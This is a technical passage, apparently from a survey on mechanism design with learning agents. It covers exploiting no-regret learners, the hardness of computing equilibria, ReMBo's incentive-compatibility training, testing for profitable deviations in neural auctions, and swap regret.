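A mean-based learner almost always plays the action with the highest score, provided its lead is large enough. Suppose the graph has three vertices and the only edge is between 1 and 2. (The proof uses much larger numbers so that the leads are large enough.) The optimiser starts with 300 rounds of setup, which lower the score of every rewarding action to −100. It then activates vertex 1 for 150 rounds, which raises the score of that vertex's rewarding action to 50, above all the others. The optimiser harvests vertex 1 for the next 50 rounds. During these rounds the learner plays that action, the optimiser collects about 1 per round, and the action's score falls by 1 per round until it is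 back at 0.

| Stage | Rewarding action 1 | Rewarding action 2 | Rewarding action 3 | Alarm for edge 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After setup | −100 | −100 | −100 | −150 |
| After activating 1 | 50 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| After harvesting 1 | 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| If the optimiser then activates 3 | 0 | −100 | 50 | 0 |
| If it activates 2 instead | 0 | 50 | −100 | 150 |

Vertex 3 has no edge to vertex 1, so the optimiser can activate and harvest it in the same way for another 50. If the optimiser activates vertex 2 instead, the edge alarm rises to 150 and harvesting doesn't lower it, so the learner plays the alarm and the optimiser earns nothing. The alarm for a single vertex is there to stop the optimiser from repeatedly activating one vertex and harvesting it for the whole game.

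An independent set with $q$ vertices therefore earns the optimiser about $qT/(6N)$. The harder part of the proof is showing that any profitable sequence contains a large independent set. The optimiser might try to escape an old alarm by playing more setup, which makes past activations count for less. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis therefore divide the game into periods in which the amount of setup grows by less than half. Within one period, the optimiser can't profitably harvest two vertices that share an edge, so the profitably harvested vertices form an independent set. If the largest such set has $q$ vertices, the total reward is at most about $6qT/N$. This argument uses only the running totals of the optimiser's actions, so it also works when the optimiser spreads its probability over many actions in each round.

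An optimiser that did well on every game would find a large independent set whenever one exists, and so would solve Dinur and Safra's problem. Together, the two bounds imply that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time optimiser can guarantee more than about 28% of the best reward in these games.

### Why zero-sum games are easy

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Every such game has a *value*, the average payoff that the optimiser can guarantee against any opponent. If the optimiser plays its best action against the learner's current probabilities, without planning ahead, it earns at least the value in every round.

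Against a no-regret learner, no other sequence of actions can earn the optimiser much more than the short-sighted one. The optimiser's average behaviour over the game is a mixed strategy, and some fixed action of the learner would limit that strategy's payoff to the value of the game or less. The learner does almost as well as it would have done with that action, so the optimiser earns at most the value plus the learner's average regret per round. If the learner's regret grows as $\sqrt T$, then over a million rounds the gap between the short-sighted optimiser and the best possible plan is on the order of 0.001 per round.

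The argument fails in other games because low regret guarantees the learner a good result only by its own payoffs. When those payoffs aren't the reverse of the optimiser's, the guarantee puts no such limit on what the optimiser could earn with a better plan.

### Finding an equilibrium to recommend

The designer of a recommender mechanism needs policies that are best responses to each other. In a one-shot game whose payoffs the designer can list, linear programming finds a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently. For stochastic games, however, Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard. This holds with only two players who take turns and a discount factor of one half. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and nobody knows an efficient method for the hardest of them, which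 include finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game.

Correlated equilibria are usually easier to find than Nash equilibria, but not in games where players take turns. If only one player acts in each state, there are no simultaneous actions for a common signal to coordinate, and finding a coarse correlated equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. The proof builds small groups of states that work like the gates of a circuit. In each state, the probability that a player chooses one of two actions represents a number between 0 and 1, and the equilibrium conditions make these numbers satisfy the gates' constraints. The result needs no further conjecture if each player's policy must be nearly optimal from every state. If the policy only has to be nearly optimal from the start of the game, hardness at a fixed level of accuracy depends on an additional conjecture about PPAD.

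These games might be unusually hard because the players take turns. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) studies games in which all players affect the rewards but only one affects how the state changes. Correlation could help here because several players can act at once, but the problem is still PPAD-complete.

A designer can avoid the difficulty by letting policies depend on the step number. She computes an equilibrium for the last step, uses its payoffs to define the game at the step before, and continues backwards. Daskalakis and colleagues also give an algorithm with which agents can learn such an equilibrium by playing, if they share a source of randomness. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of states, steps and actions per agent, and it avoids the exponential growth in the number of agents of earlier methods for learning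 Markov policies. Its guarantee is loose, however, because the bound on the number of practice games grows with the tenth power of the number of steps.

With stationary policies, ReMBo's designer can therefore face the hard case. This makes little difference in the lane-changing game, because a driver's position on the road already shows which step she has reached. It matters more in games where the same states recur.

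Checking an equilibrium is much easier than finding one. Once every agent's Markov policy is fixed, the designer solves one ordinary Markov decision process per agent to see whether that agent could gain by deviating. Agents can do the same calculation, so although the designer may struggle to find good policies to recommend, each agent can quickly compute its best deviation from the policies she publishes.

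### Does hardness protect a mechanism?

If no agent can find a profitable lie, a mechanism might work as well as if no such lie existed. Researchers studied this idea early on in voting, where every deterministic rule that could elect any of three or more candidates, except dictatorship, sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) gives a rule under which the winner is quick to compute but a successful misreport is NP-hard to find. Two years later, Bartholdi and Orlin proved that manipulating the single transferable vote, which Ireland and Malta use for their parliaments, is also NP-hard.

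Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, built the idea into the definition of truthfulness. They studied auctions of many items at once, where the standard truthful mechanism has to find the best possible allocation, an NP-hard problem. If the auctioneer uses a faster approximate method with the same payment rule, bidders can almost always gain by lying in some situations. Nisan and Ronen describe what an agent knows by a function $b_i$. For each combination of the others' actions that the agent has worked out, $b_i(a_{-i})$ is the best reply it has found. An action $a_i$ is *feasibly dominant* if

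$$u_i(a_i,a_{-i})\ge u_i(b_i(a_{-i}),a_{-i})$$

for every $a_{-i}$ that the function covers. A mechanism is *feasibly truthful* if honesty is feasibly dominant, so that no agent knows of a situation in which it could do better by lying.

In Nisan and Ronen's "second-chance" mechanism, each agent submits its values together with an appeal, a program that can propose a different set of reports. The auctioneer runs the approximate method on the original reports and on every proposal, then keeps the allocation with the highest total value according to the original reports. The payments tie each honest bidder's gain to that total, so a lie helps only if it leads the method to a better allocation. An agent that knows of such a lie can put it in the appeal and still report its values honestly, as long as the appeal runs within the auctioneer's time limit.

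*Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, discussed in the background section, makes a stronger case for relying on computational hardness. It describes settings where the designer uses a mechanism that rewards a hard-to-compute lie. The designer does as well as under the best truthful mechanism if the agent finds the lie, and strictly better if the agent can't.

However, NP-hardness means only that no efficient method works in every case, and most cases may be easy. Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, tested elections with random and real votes. In almost all of them, a computer could easily find a successful manipulation by a single voter or prove that there was none. A voter may not need to search for a manipulation at all. Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan (2008), in *Elections Can Be Manipulated Often*, proved that with three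 candidates, a random misreport by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability under any rule that treats the candidates alike and is far from a dictatorship.

The hard games against learners are also special cases. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis balance the alarms precisely against the rewarding actions, and they leave open how much random noise could be added to the payoffs before their result no longer holds. Assos and colleagues note that efficient methods exist for an optimiser facing a learner with a short memory, and for several kinds of auction and contract. Auctions are also where principals are most likely to use learning agents.

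An agent only needs a deviation that beats honesty, even if it isn't the best one. In the second-price auction with values of 0.4 and 0.5, the weaker principal gained about 0.13 per auction by declaring a value of 1. A player in the Chicken example can find the profitable double deviation by hand. The independent-set games show that an efficient optimiser can sometimes be stuck far below the best possible reward, but a designer would have to prove something similar for her own mechanism before relying on that limit.

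Any such protection also depends on the principal's resources, because feasible truthfulness is relative to the function $b_i$, which changes whenever a principal buys more computing power or better software. A mechanism could be feasibly truthful for small firms but not for large ones, and the small firms might then be harmed by lies that only the large ones can find. An expensive search can also be worthwhile in a repeated interaction, because the principal can use the same lie thousands of times.

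Cryptographic problems offer a stronger form of hardness because they appear to be hard in typical cases as well as in the worst ones. The parity result shows that a policy can contain a cryptographic secret. But the secret protects the mechanism only while the policy stays private, and ReMBo shows every participant everyone else's policy.

The designer also faces the agents' search problem, because to verify that a mechanism is incentive compatible, she has to find each agent's best deviation, or at least show that no deviation gains much. If hardness stops the agents from finding profitable deviations, it will usually stop her too, and a failed search doesn't show that there are none. An agent with a better method may find one after the mechanism is running. When the mechanism recommends Markov policies and the number of states is manageable, both searches are feasible. Hardness then no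 longer keeps agents from finding profitable deviations, but the designer can measure how much each agent would gain by deviating.

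## Training a recommender mechanism and testing its incentives

A designer who can measure how much each agent would gain by deviating can train the mechanism to reduce that gain. During training, an outer learner adjusts the recommended policies while inner learners look for the most profitable way to lie, disobey or stay out. The best deviations change whenever the policies do, so the inner learners' earlier answers go out of date.

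This training is not guaranteed to find the best mechanism. Zhang and Conitzer proved that, even with a single agent that reports repeatedly, it is NP-hard over long horizons to guarantee more than about seven eighths of the best achievable result.

### How ReMBo's training works

ReMBo is a neural network that takes the state and the reported types and gives each agent an action. Training adjusts the network to reduce

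$$\mathcal L=\alpha_0\,\mathcal L_{\text{welfare}}+\alpha_1\,\mathcal L_{\text{IC}}+\alpha_2\,\mathcal L_{\text{IR}}.$$

The welfare loss falls as the agents' total reward rises. The other two losses penalise profitable deviations by agents that take part (IC, for incentive compatibility) and by agents that stay out (IR, for individual rationality). Guresti and colleagues set $\alpha_0$ to 1 and the other weights between 20 and 100. Because the IC and IR losses are penalties and not strict limits, the trained mechanism may still let an agent profit from lying if preventing it would reduce welfare too much.

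For the welfare loss, ReMBo can use any method that trains agents to cooperate. Guresti and colleagues try three. MA-TD3 trains policies using a *critic*, a network that estimates future reward. VDN adds up separate value estimates for each agent, and DQN-T learns from the whole team's reward.

The incentive loss is harder to compute. The direct approach would train a new deviating policy for every agent and every false report each time the mechanism changed, which would require a complete run of reinforcement learning for each small update. ReMBo replaces these runs with two learned estimates. $Q_i$ estimates what agent $i$ would earn by taking a given action now and deviating as profitably as it can afterwards. $V_i$ estimates what it would earn by being honest and obedient. The loss for agent $i$ is

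$$\mathcal L^i_{\text{IC}}=\mathbb E_s\Big[\sum_{\theta_i'}\sum_{a_i}\max\big\{0,\;Q_i(s,a_i,\mathcal M_{-i}(\theta_i',\theta_{-i});\theta_i)-V_i(s,\mathcal M(\theta);\theta_i)\big\}\Big],$$

where $s$ is a starting state and the sums cover every possible report and action.

Suppose a driver who reports honestly and obeys the recommendation expects a total delay of 20 minutes, so $V_i=-20$. She can make two possible reports and choose between two lanes, and the estimated values of the four combinations are −22, −20, −18 and −19. The last two improve on −20 by 2 and 1, so the penalty is 3, although the most she can gain is 2. Because the penalty is the sum of the gains, it is at least as large as the biggest gain, and it is zero only when no combination is profitable. Both statements assume that the estimates are accurate.

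ReMBo improves $Q_i$ a little at a time, by moving it towards the target

$$y=r_i+\gamma\max_{a_i'}Q_i(s',a_i',\mathcal M_{-i};\theta_i).$$

The target for $Q_i$ is the reward the agent just received plus the discounted value of its best next action while the others follow the mechanism. The target for $V_i$ is similar, except that agent $i$ follows the mechanism too. The published formula for $Q_i$ leaves it unclear whether the false report $\theta_i'$ affects what the others do after the current step. In the loss, the report determines their current actions, but the target doesn't show it affecting their later ones. If the code matches the formula, the estimate could miss lies that benefit the agent only later in the game.

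Gradient descent also requires computing how a small change in the network would change the loss, but a driver either stays in her lane or switches. ReMBo uses a standard workaround, the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax estimator. It computes the loss from one definite action, such as staying, but computes the gradient as if the choice were a blend, such as 60% staying and 40% switching, whose proportions can shift smoothly. The gradient is only approximate because the critics evaluated the definite action, not the blend.

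The participation loss trains the separate policies that the remaining agents follow if one stays out. Because the agents never use these policies when everyone participates, making them harsher doesn't reduce welfare, so training pushes them towards the worst possible punishment for the absentee. But the remaining agents may not want to carry out that punishment. In the Chicken game from the earlier section, the harshest response to an absentee is to dare. If a bold absentee also dares, a cautious player who dares gets 0, when yielding would give her 1. Guresti and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that the agents' policies are code, which is hard to rewrite and retrain during play. This argument is weaker for agents that keep learning.

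All the estimates use the same *replay buffer*, a store of past states, joint actions, rewards and next states. If a driver once switched lanes at random, that record can help estimate the total delay, the value of disobeying and the value of staying out. At each step of a simulated game, the agents take the recommended actions with some random exploration. ReMBo stores the result, draws a small batch of records from the buffer, and updates the value estimates and then the mechanism.

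### What the experiments found

Guresti and colleagues ran each of the three methods with and without the incentive losses, using five random seeds. In the congestion games, an agent's type is either its destination or both its start and destination, and some roads get slower as more agents use them.

| Game | Agents | Welfare with ReMBo | Incentives with ReMBo | How they measured incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
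| Chicken and Stag Hunt | 2 | Usually lower | Better, especially against lying in Chicken | Exactly |
| Lane changing | 15 or 30 | Usually higher, except with VDN | Better, though plain VDN slowly gets close | With trained critics |
| Two congestion games | 10 | Mixed | Better in every case | With trained critics |

In Stag Hunt, the lower welfare follows from the payoffs. A player who prefers stag gets 3 if both hunt stag, 0 for hunting stag alone and 1 for hunting rabbit. A player who prefers rabbit gets 3 for hunting rabbit, whatever the other does, and 2 if both hunt stag. When the players have different preferences, total reward is highest, at 5, if both hunt stag. But the player who prefers rabbit would disobey a recommendation to hunt stag, so both players will follow their recommendations only if both are told to hunt rabbit, for a total of 4. If the two preferences are equally likely,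 the highest possible average total is 5.5 per round, but it falls to 5 if no player can have a reason to deviate. A method that ignores incentives can therefore score higher on welfare by recommending an action that one player would refuse to take.

The earlier worked example showed that a deterministic mechanism for Chicken still leaves one player with a reason to lie, so ReMBo can only reduce the gains from lying. Without its incentive losses, those gains were several times larger.

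The higher welfare in lane changing is more surprising. The baselines maximise only total reward, so their best possible mechanism is at least as good on welfare as any that also satisfies incentive conditions. If ReMBo scores higher, training must have failed to find that mechanism for the baselines. Guresti and colleagues suggest that the search for deviations improves exploration by adding unusual experiences to the shared buffer. Their published pseudocode offers little support for this, because it only stores games in which the agents follow the current mechanism with random exploration. The penalties could still help by changing what the mechanism recommends during training, but no experiment isolates the cause.

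The incentive results for the larger games are weaker evidence than those for Chicken and Stag Hunt. For those two small games, the team computed every possible deviation. For the larger ones, they used the critics' estimates at the end of training, and ReMBo had trained its mechanism to score well on those same estimates. If a critic misses a profitable deviation, the training does not push the mechanism to remove it. The baselines were not trained against the critics, so this error could favour ReMBo. The team also published the critics' estimates for the small games, so readers can compare them with the exact values, but accuracy in two-player games with no changing state is weak evidence of accuracy with 30 drivers.

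A designer who can pay the agents doesn't have to accept violations while the mechanism is learning. In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, by Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), the designer pays workers to label images without knowing the right labels or how the workers' observations are related. The designer sets payments that make honesty optimal for every relationship still consistent with the data, then reduces them as the estimates improve. With high probability, honesty remains optimal in every round, and the extra cost over $T$ rounds with $N$ workers grows roughly as $N\sqrt T$. The method assumes that workers care only about their current payment, and it doesn't apply to ReMBo, which has no payments.

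### Putting the agents' learning inside the designer's environment

ReMBo's incentive loss targets the best available deviation, however an agent might find it. A designer who knows how the agents learn can instead train the mechanism against their actual responses. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2022; expanded October 2026) does this for a *leader* who commits to a policy and *followers* who adapt to it. The followers use a known algorithm, which doesn't have to reach an equilibrium.

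Each training episode has two phases. During the response phase, the followers' algorithm runs inside the simulation and tries out responses to the leader's policy, while the leader receives no reward. During the reward phase, the followers keep what they have learned and the leader plays the game once for reward. The leader faces a single decision process with hidden information, because the followers' learning is part of the environment.

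The leader must use the same policy in both phases so that it can't show the followers one policy while they learn and then switch to another. With this restriction, Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the best policy in the combined process is also the best commitment against followers who use that learning algorithm.

The leader also has to learn from its actions in the response phase, even though those actions produce no reward directly. Suppose it plays 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The follower observes one action in the response phase and copies it in the game. The leader gains 2 if the follower plays 1, but loses 1 if it plays 1 itself. Its expected payoff is $2p-p=p$, so it should always play 1. An update based only on the reward phase accounts for the loss from playing 1 but not for the effect on the follower, so it pushes $p$ towards zero.

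In one application, the leader decides which of two buyers gets an item and wants it to go to whoever values it more. The first buyer values it at 0.2 with probability 0.8 and at 1 otherwise. The second values it at 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. If the leader can only make take-it-or-leave-it offers, its best plan is to offer the item to the second buyer for 0.2 and, if refused, to give it to the first. The item then goes to the wrong buyer only when the values are 1 and 0.4, and its average value to the recipient is 0.38. If each buyer can first send one of two messages, the leader can raise this average to 0.44, the same as if it knew their values. All 25 training runs reached 0.44.

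Multiplicative-weights agents chose the buyers' messages and kept learning until no type of buyer could gain more than 0.05 by switching to a fixed message. With two messages and a few types, the team could compute every such gain directly, without a trained critic. The check covers only switches to one fixed message, and the tolerance is large compared with some payoffs, such as the 0.10 that a low-value first buyer expects. In this example, though, the buyers' strategies are an exact equilibrium.

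Another application tests what the designer gains by training against a particular learning rule. A platform chooses which of two sellers to display, and the sellers set prices by reinforcement learning. The learned display rules gave consumers an average surplus of 0.697, 8.4% more than the best fixed price cap. This was less than the 0.736 average from a simple rule that favours the cheaper seller, because five of the 25 training runs ended with poor display rules. One of the best learned rules achieved 0.755. When the sellers' costs were low, this rule led them to the better prices in all 25 tests, while the simple rule did so in 20.

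The two rules differ only in which sellers they display when prices are unequal, which affects what the sellers learn while they are still experimenting. Gerstgrasser and colleagues don't know whether the advantage would hold with a different learning algorithm. They also warn that a leader may exploit errors in its simulated followers and then fail with real ones. ReMBo's approach depends less on how agents learn, but it needs an accurate estimate of the best deviation.

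### Why a failed search proves little

The usual way to test a finished mechanism is to search for profitable deviations and report the largest gain. Let $G$ be the most an agent could gain and $\hat G$ the most the search found. Since an agent could use any deviation that the search tried,

$$\hat G\le G,$$

apart from sampling error. A search that finds a gain of 0.3 shows that agents have at least that much reason to deviate. A search that finds nothing doesn't show that they have no reason to. A critic's estimate is harder to interpret, because it can be too high or too low and so doesn't bound the true gain in either direction.

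Auctions run by neural networks, which decide who gets each item and what everyone pays, show how far a search can fall short. Training doesn't guarantee truthfulness, and *Conformalized Strategy-Proof Auctions* (2024) describes low regret as the usual evidence that bidders have little reason to lie. Regret is the most a bidder could gain by misreporting, given everyone else's bids.

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) retested several of these systems. The standard test starts from random false bids and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that raises the bidder's profit. The systems' developers had searched to very different extents. RegretNet's test used 1,000 starting points and 2,000 steps from each, while RegretFormer's used one starting point and 1,000 steps. The results for three bidders and ten items were as follows.

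| System | Originally measured regret | Regret after a better search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00162 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.00156 | 0.00473 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.00517 | 0.36580 | 6.18 |

RegretFormer's bidders could gain about 70 times more by lying than the original test found. That test had put its regret only slightly above the others'. Its apparent 11% revenue advantage over them assumes that bidders are honest, so it is a poor guide to what the auction would really earn.

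The problem can be hard to notice because a short search can greatly underestimate regret. For ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, a three-hour search found a regret of 0.00015, while a 217-hour search found 0.00524. Training with a weak search makes this worse because it reduces only the gains from misreporting that the search can find.

You and colleagues also give a way to detect some failures with little computation. A bidder could lie about one item and be honest about the rest, so the gain from the best single-item lie is a lower bound on regret. With 1,000 possible bids for each of ten items, testing every single-item lie takes 10,000 evaluations per bidder, while testing every combination would take $10^{30}$. For ALGnet with three bidders, the best single-item lie gained 0.00217, which is enough to prove that the original regret figure of 0.00156 was too low.

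Their improved search uses the best single-item lies as starting points. In the five-bidder case, it took 1.2 hours to match the result of the 217-hour search. In auctions with two items, where they could also try every combination, it came within 0.00001 of the true regret. No such check exists for ten items, so the improved figures are still lower bounds on the true regret.

Testing policies is even harder because the search has to cover double deviations. Unless the designer can find the exact best deviation by working backwards, as in the previous section, she has to train a deviating agent. That training may get stuck, just as the search over bids does.

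### Exact answers and sampled ones

Even when each case is easy to check, there may be too many cases. Dube proves that exact certification is intractable in general by building a mechanism around a logical formula. One agent can report its true type or a false one, and each other agent's type sets one variable of the formula to true or false. The first agent gets 1 if it lies and the formula is true, and 0 otherwise, so it can gain from lying in some situation if and only if the formula has a solution. Its average gain from lying is the fraction of combinations of the other agents' types that make the formula true. With three other agents, a formula that is true for five of the eight combinations gives an average gain of $5/8$.

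Deciding whether this mechanism is truthful is therefore as hard as deciding whether a formula has no solution, and computing the average gain is as hard as counting the solutions. No efficient method exists for either unless widely held conjectures are false. The difficulty arises when a short description covers a huge number of cases. The check is easy if the designer can list every type and message in a table, but in the larger lane-changing game, 30 drivers, each with two possible destinations, have over a billion combinations of types.

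A designer can instead test a random sample of type combinations. Dube applies a bound by Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, under which the sample size needed is of the order of

$$N\approx\frac{H^2\big(d+\ln(n/\delta)\big)}{\epsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and further logarithms. Payoffs lie between 0 and $H$, $n$ is the number of agents, $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error and $\delta$ is the chance that the result is off by more than that. Halving the error takes about four times as many samples. The number of agents matters much less: with $\delta=0.05$, going from 10 agents to 1,000 only raises $\ln(n/\delta)$ from 5.3 to 9.9.

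The remaining quantity, $d$, measures how complicated the agents' possible gains are as a function of their types. It is a small constant for agents that multiply reported values by a single number, but it could be very large for neural networks that choose actions over many steps.

The bound also covers only sampling error. If the search misses the best lie in every sampled case, more samples will make the estimate more precise, but it will still be too low. Dube therefore recommends scoring each case with a method that doesn't underestimate the gain, then adding a margin for sampling error. The two suggested methods are an integer programming method, developed by Curry and colleagues in 2020, that finds the exact best lie against certain neural networks, and an improved search from many starting points. Only the exact method supports a guarantee, because the search can still miss the best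 lie.

### What happens after an update

A test result applies to the version of the agents that the designer tested. Dube proposes a certificate that records the mechanism, an identifier for the agents' exact version, the estimated gain, the confidence level and the number of samples. If the agents change only slightly, the designer may not have to start again.

Suppose an update changes each agent's message by at most $\Delta$ for any report. Suppose also that an agent's payoff changes by at most $L$ times the total change in everyone's messages. With $n$ agents, any payoff then changes by at most $Ln\Delta$. In the worst case, the best lie becomes more profitable by this amount and honesty becomes less profitable by the same amount, so

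$$G_{\text{new}}\le G_{\text{old}}+2Ln\Delta.$$

With $L=1$, $n=10$ and $\Delta=0.01$, the possible gain from misreporting rises by at most $2\times1\times10\times0.01=0.2$. If the designer had certified a gain of at most 0.05, the guaranteed bound after the update is 0.25. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this is a much weaker guarantee, even though each message changed by only 0.01. The actual increase may be much smaller, but the designer would have to test again to find out.

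The designer can also decide in advance how much slack to allow. If she advertises her last estimate plus 0.2, she can accept ten updates of 0.001 each before she must retest. The amount of testing then depends on how much the agents change in total, not on how often they change. With a total drift of 0.05, she needs at most six certificates, including the original. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, all six hold with a probability of at least 94%.

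The condition on payoffs rules out some common mechanisms. In a one-item auction, raising a bid by a cent can change the winner, so no fixed $L$ works for every set of bids. The result also assumes that each agent sends a single message. A small change in a driving policy can send a car into a different lane at the first junction, and the other drivers' policies will then respond to a different state. Dube's bound would need to handle many steps before it could cover ReMBo. If a provider changes its model without telling anyone, the designer also has no value of $\Delta$ to use.

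### What an incentive test should report

Testers should report the most profitable deviation they found, so that others can reproduce it, and state whether the gain is exact, a lower bound, an upper bound or a critic's estimate. If they used a search, they should also report how many starting points and steps they used and whether the gain had stopped rising as they added more, so that readers can judge the search as well as its result. They should also run the search on a smaller version of the mechanism where they can compute the largest gain exactly.

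To search for profitable deviations independently of the training, testers should freeze the mechanism and train new deviating agents against it, without using the critics that helped to build it. Each of these agents needs to be able to lie and also disobey its recommendation, or to opt out of the mechanism. Testers should also report how they expect the other agents to behave, because a test against fixed policies can miss gains that come from changing what rivals learn.

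The report should give results separately for each type, rather than averaging them as in ReMBo's conditions, and compare them with what that type earns by being honest. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (2019) similarly distinguishes regret for one known valuation from the worst-case regret over all valuations. It also aims to provide a measure of certainty with each estimate, which for sampled types means giving the sample size and confidence level. The report should also list each agent's version and the changes that would trigger a new test.

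A test of this kind seems to need little computation for the smaller lane-changing game. If a driver's choices have no random effects, as the published description suggests, she has eight possible sequences of lanes and two possible reports, or 16 combinations. Checking all 15 drivers takes 240 simulated games for each set of destinations, and checking whether any of them would rather stay out takes another 120. These checks find the best deviation in every case tested, so the only remaining error is from sampling the destinations.

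## Steering agents that keep learning

The tests in the previous section hold a mechanism fixed and search for an agent's best deviation. An agent that is still learning may not find that deviation, and may not respond well to the current rules, because it judges each action by how well that action did in the past. A designer can exploit this by changing the rules over time, or use it to move agents to an outcome that is good for them, sometimes at little cost.

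### Selling to a buyer that learns

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, study a seller who offers an item to the same buyer in every round. In their main example, the buyer's value is random in each round. It is 1/4 half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The seller knows these probabilities but not the value in any round. A seller who posts the same price every round can earn at most 1/4 per round on average.

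Suppose the buyer uses a mean-based learner, such as multiplicative weights, and keeps a separate record for each value. The seller accepts only two bids. A bid of 0 gets nothing and costs nothing. A bid of 1 wins the item, which is free in the first half of the game and costs 1 in the second half. Over 1,200 rounds, the buyer behaves as follows:

- When its value is 1, it always bids 1, because winning never loses it money.
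- When its value is 1/2, it gains 1/2 from each win in the first half and loses 1/2 from each win in the second. Its total from bidding 1 stays positive until the last round, so it keeps bidding 1.
- When its value is 1/4, it gains 1/4 from each early win and loses 3/4 from each later one. Its total reaches zero around round 800, and it then switches to 0.

The seller earns 1 per round from round 601 to round 800 and 1/2 per round on average after that, for a total of 400. The best fixed price would have earned 300.

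The buyer has almost no regret. At values of 1/4 and 1/2 it nets about zero, the same as if it had never bid, and at a value of 1 it couldn't have done better. After round 800, it mistakenly keeps overpaying at a value of 1/2, even though its record at a value of 1/4 has already led it to stop bidding at that value. By allowing more bid options and staggering their free and expensive periods, the seller can take nearly all of the buyer's value, which is close to 600 here. The seller can fix this schedule in advance and use it for any distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers.

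This auction is unlike any real one because it leads the buyer to bid above its value. Even if the buyer never bids above its value, the seller can profit from a first-price auction whose minimum price falls over time. In the same example, suppose a bid of 1/2 wins from the start and a bid of 1/4 wins only after round 400. When its value is 1, the buyer keeps bidding 1/2 to the end, because the total profit from bidding 1/4 takes the remaining 800 rounds to catch up with the total from bidding 1/2. The seller earns 350. This kind of pricing is more plausible than the first auction. Braverman and colleagues point out that search engines rarely publish how they set minimum prices, so even an advertiser with no rivals may face prices that respond to its past bids.

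### Beating the commitment value

To say how much an optimiser gains from a learner's mistakes, we need to know what it could earn without them. The usual benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*. The optimiser publicly commits to a mixed strategy $\alpha$, and the learner plays a best response $b$. The optimiser's highest possible payoff is then

$$V=\max_{\alpha}\;\max_{b\in BR(\alpha)}u_O(\alpha,b),$$

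where $BR(\alpha)$ is the set of best responses to $\alpha$. In the auction example, $V$ is the 1/4 per round that the best fixed price earns.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that an optimiser can earn arbitrarily close to $V$ per round against any no-regret learner, provided none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. The optimiser repeats its commitment strategy with a small adjustment that makes the learner strictly prefer the intended response. This guarantee can fail with more than one learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an optimiser facing two no-regret learners earns less than its Stackelberg value, which is calculated by assuming that the learners play a Nash equilibrium.

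Against a mean-based learner, the optimiser can sometimes do much better than $V$. The following game is a version of one by Deng, Schneider and Sivan. The optimiser chooses the row, the learner chooses the column, and each cell gives the optimiser's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the optimiser commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle. If the optimiser plays Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 on average whatever the learner does, so $V=0$.

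Now suppose the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The learner's actions have these total scores:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left until about round 550 and then switches to Right. Middle is the best response to Bottom, but its score doesn't catch up with Right's until the last round. The optimiser therefore earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, or 0.9 per round over the whole game, ignoring the few rounds the learner takes to settle on an action.

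Deng, Schneider and Sivan describe the optimiser's plan against a mean-based learner as a path through the space of possible scores. They conjecture that some best plan either has no more steps than the learner has actions, or repeats a pattern of at most that length. Finding the best plan is intractable in general, as the section on best responses showed, but a two-step plan was enough to beat the Stackelberg value here.

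### Swap regret

The learner in this example earns a total of 0. It gains 50 from Left while the optimiser plays Top, loses 50 before it switches, and earns nothing from Right. No fixed action would have earned more than 0, so its ordinary regret is zero. But if it had played Middle every time it played Right, it would have earned 450 more. *Swap regret* measures this kind of missed gain:

$$\text{SwapReg}=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_L(a_t,\pi(b_t))-u_L(a_t,b_t)\big],$$

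where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the optimiser's and learner's actions in round $t$, and $\pi$ is a rule that names a replacement for each of the learner's actions. Internal regret, which the background section introduced, allows only one action to change, while swap regret allows all of them to change at once. A *no-swap-regret learner* is one whose average swap regret goes to zero.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan prove that an optimiser can earn at most $V$ per round against such a learner, plus an amount that vanishes over time. In the rounds where the learner plays Right, the optimiser's actions form some mixture of Top and Bottom. If Right were clearly worse than another response to that mixture, the learner would have swap regret. Since it has almost none, Right must be close to a best response, so the optimiser could have earned about the same by committing to the mixture. By definition, no commitment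 earns more than $V$. The same argument applies to each of the learner's other actions.

Low ordinary regret is enough to protect a learner that has only two actions, because it then implies low swap regret, and it is also enough in constant-sum games. In general, though, a learner needs low swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learner without it, there is a game in which the optimiser's gain above $V$ grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

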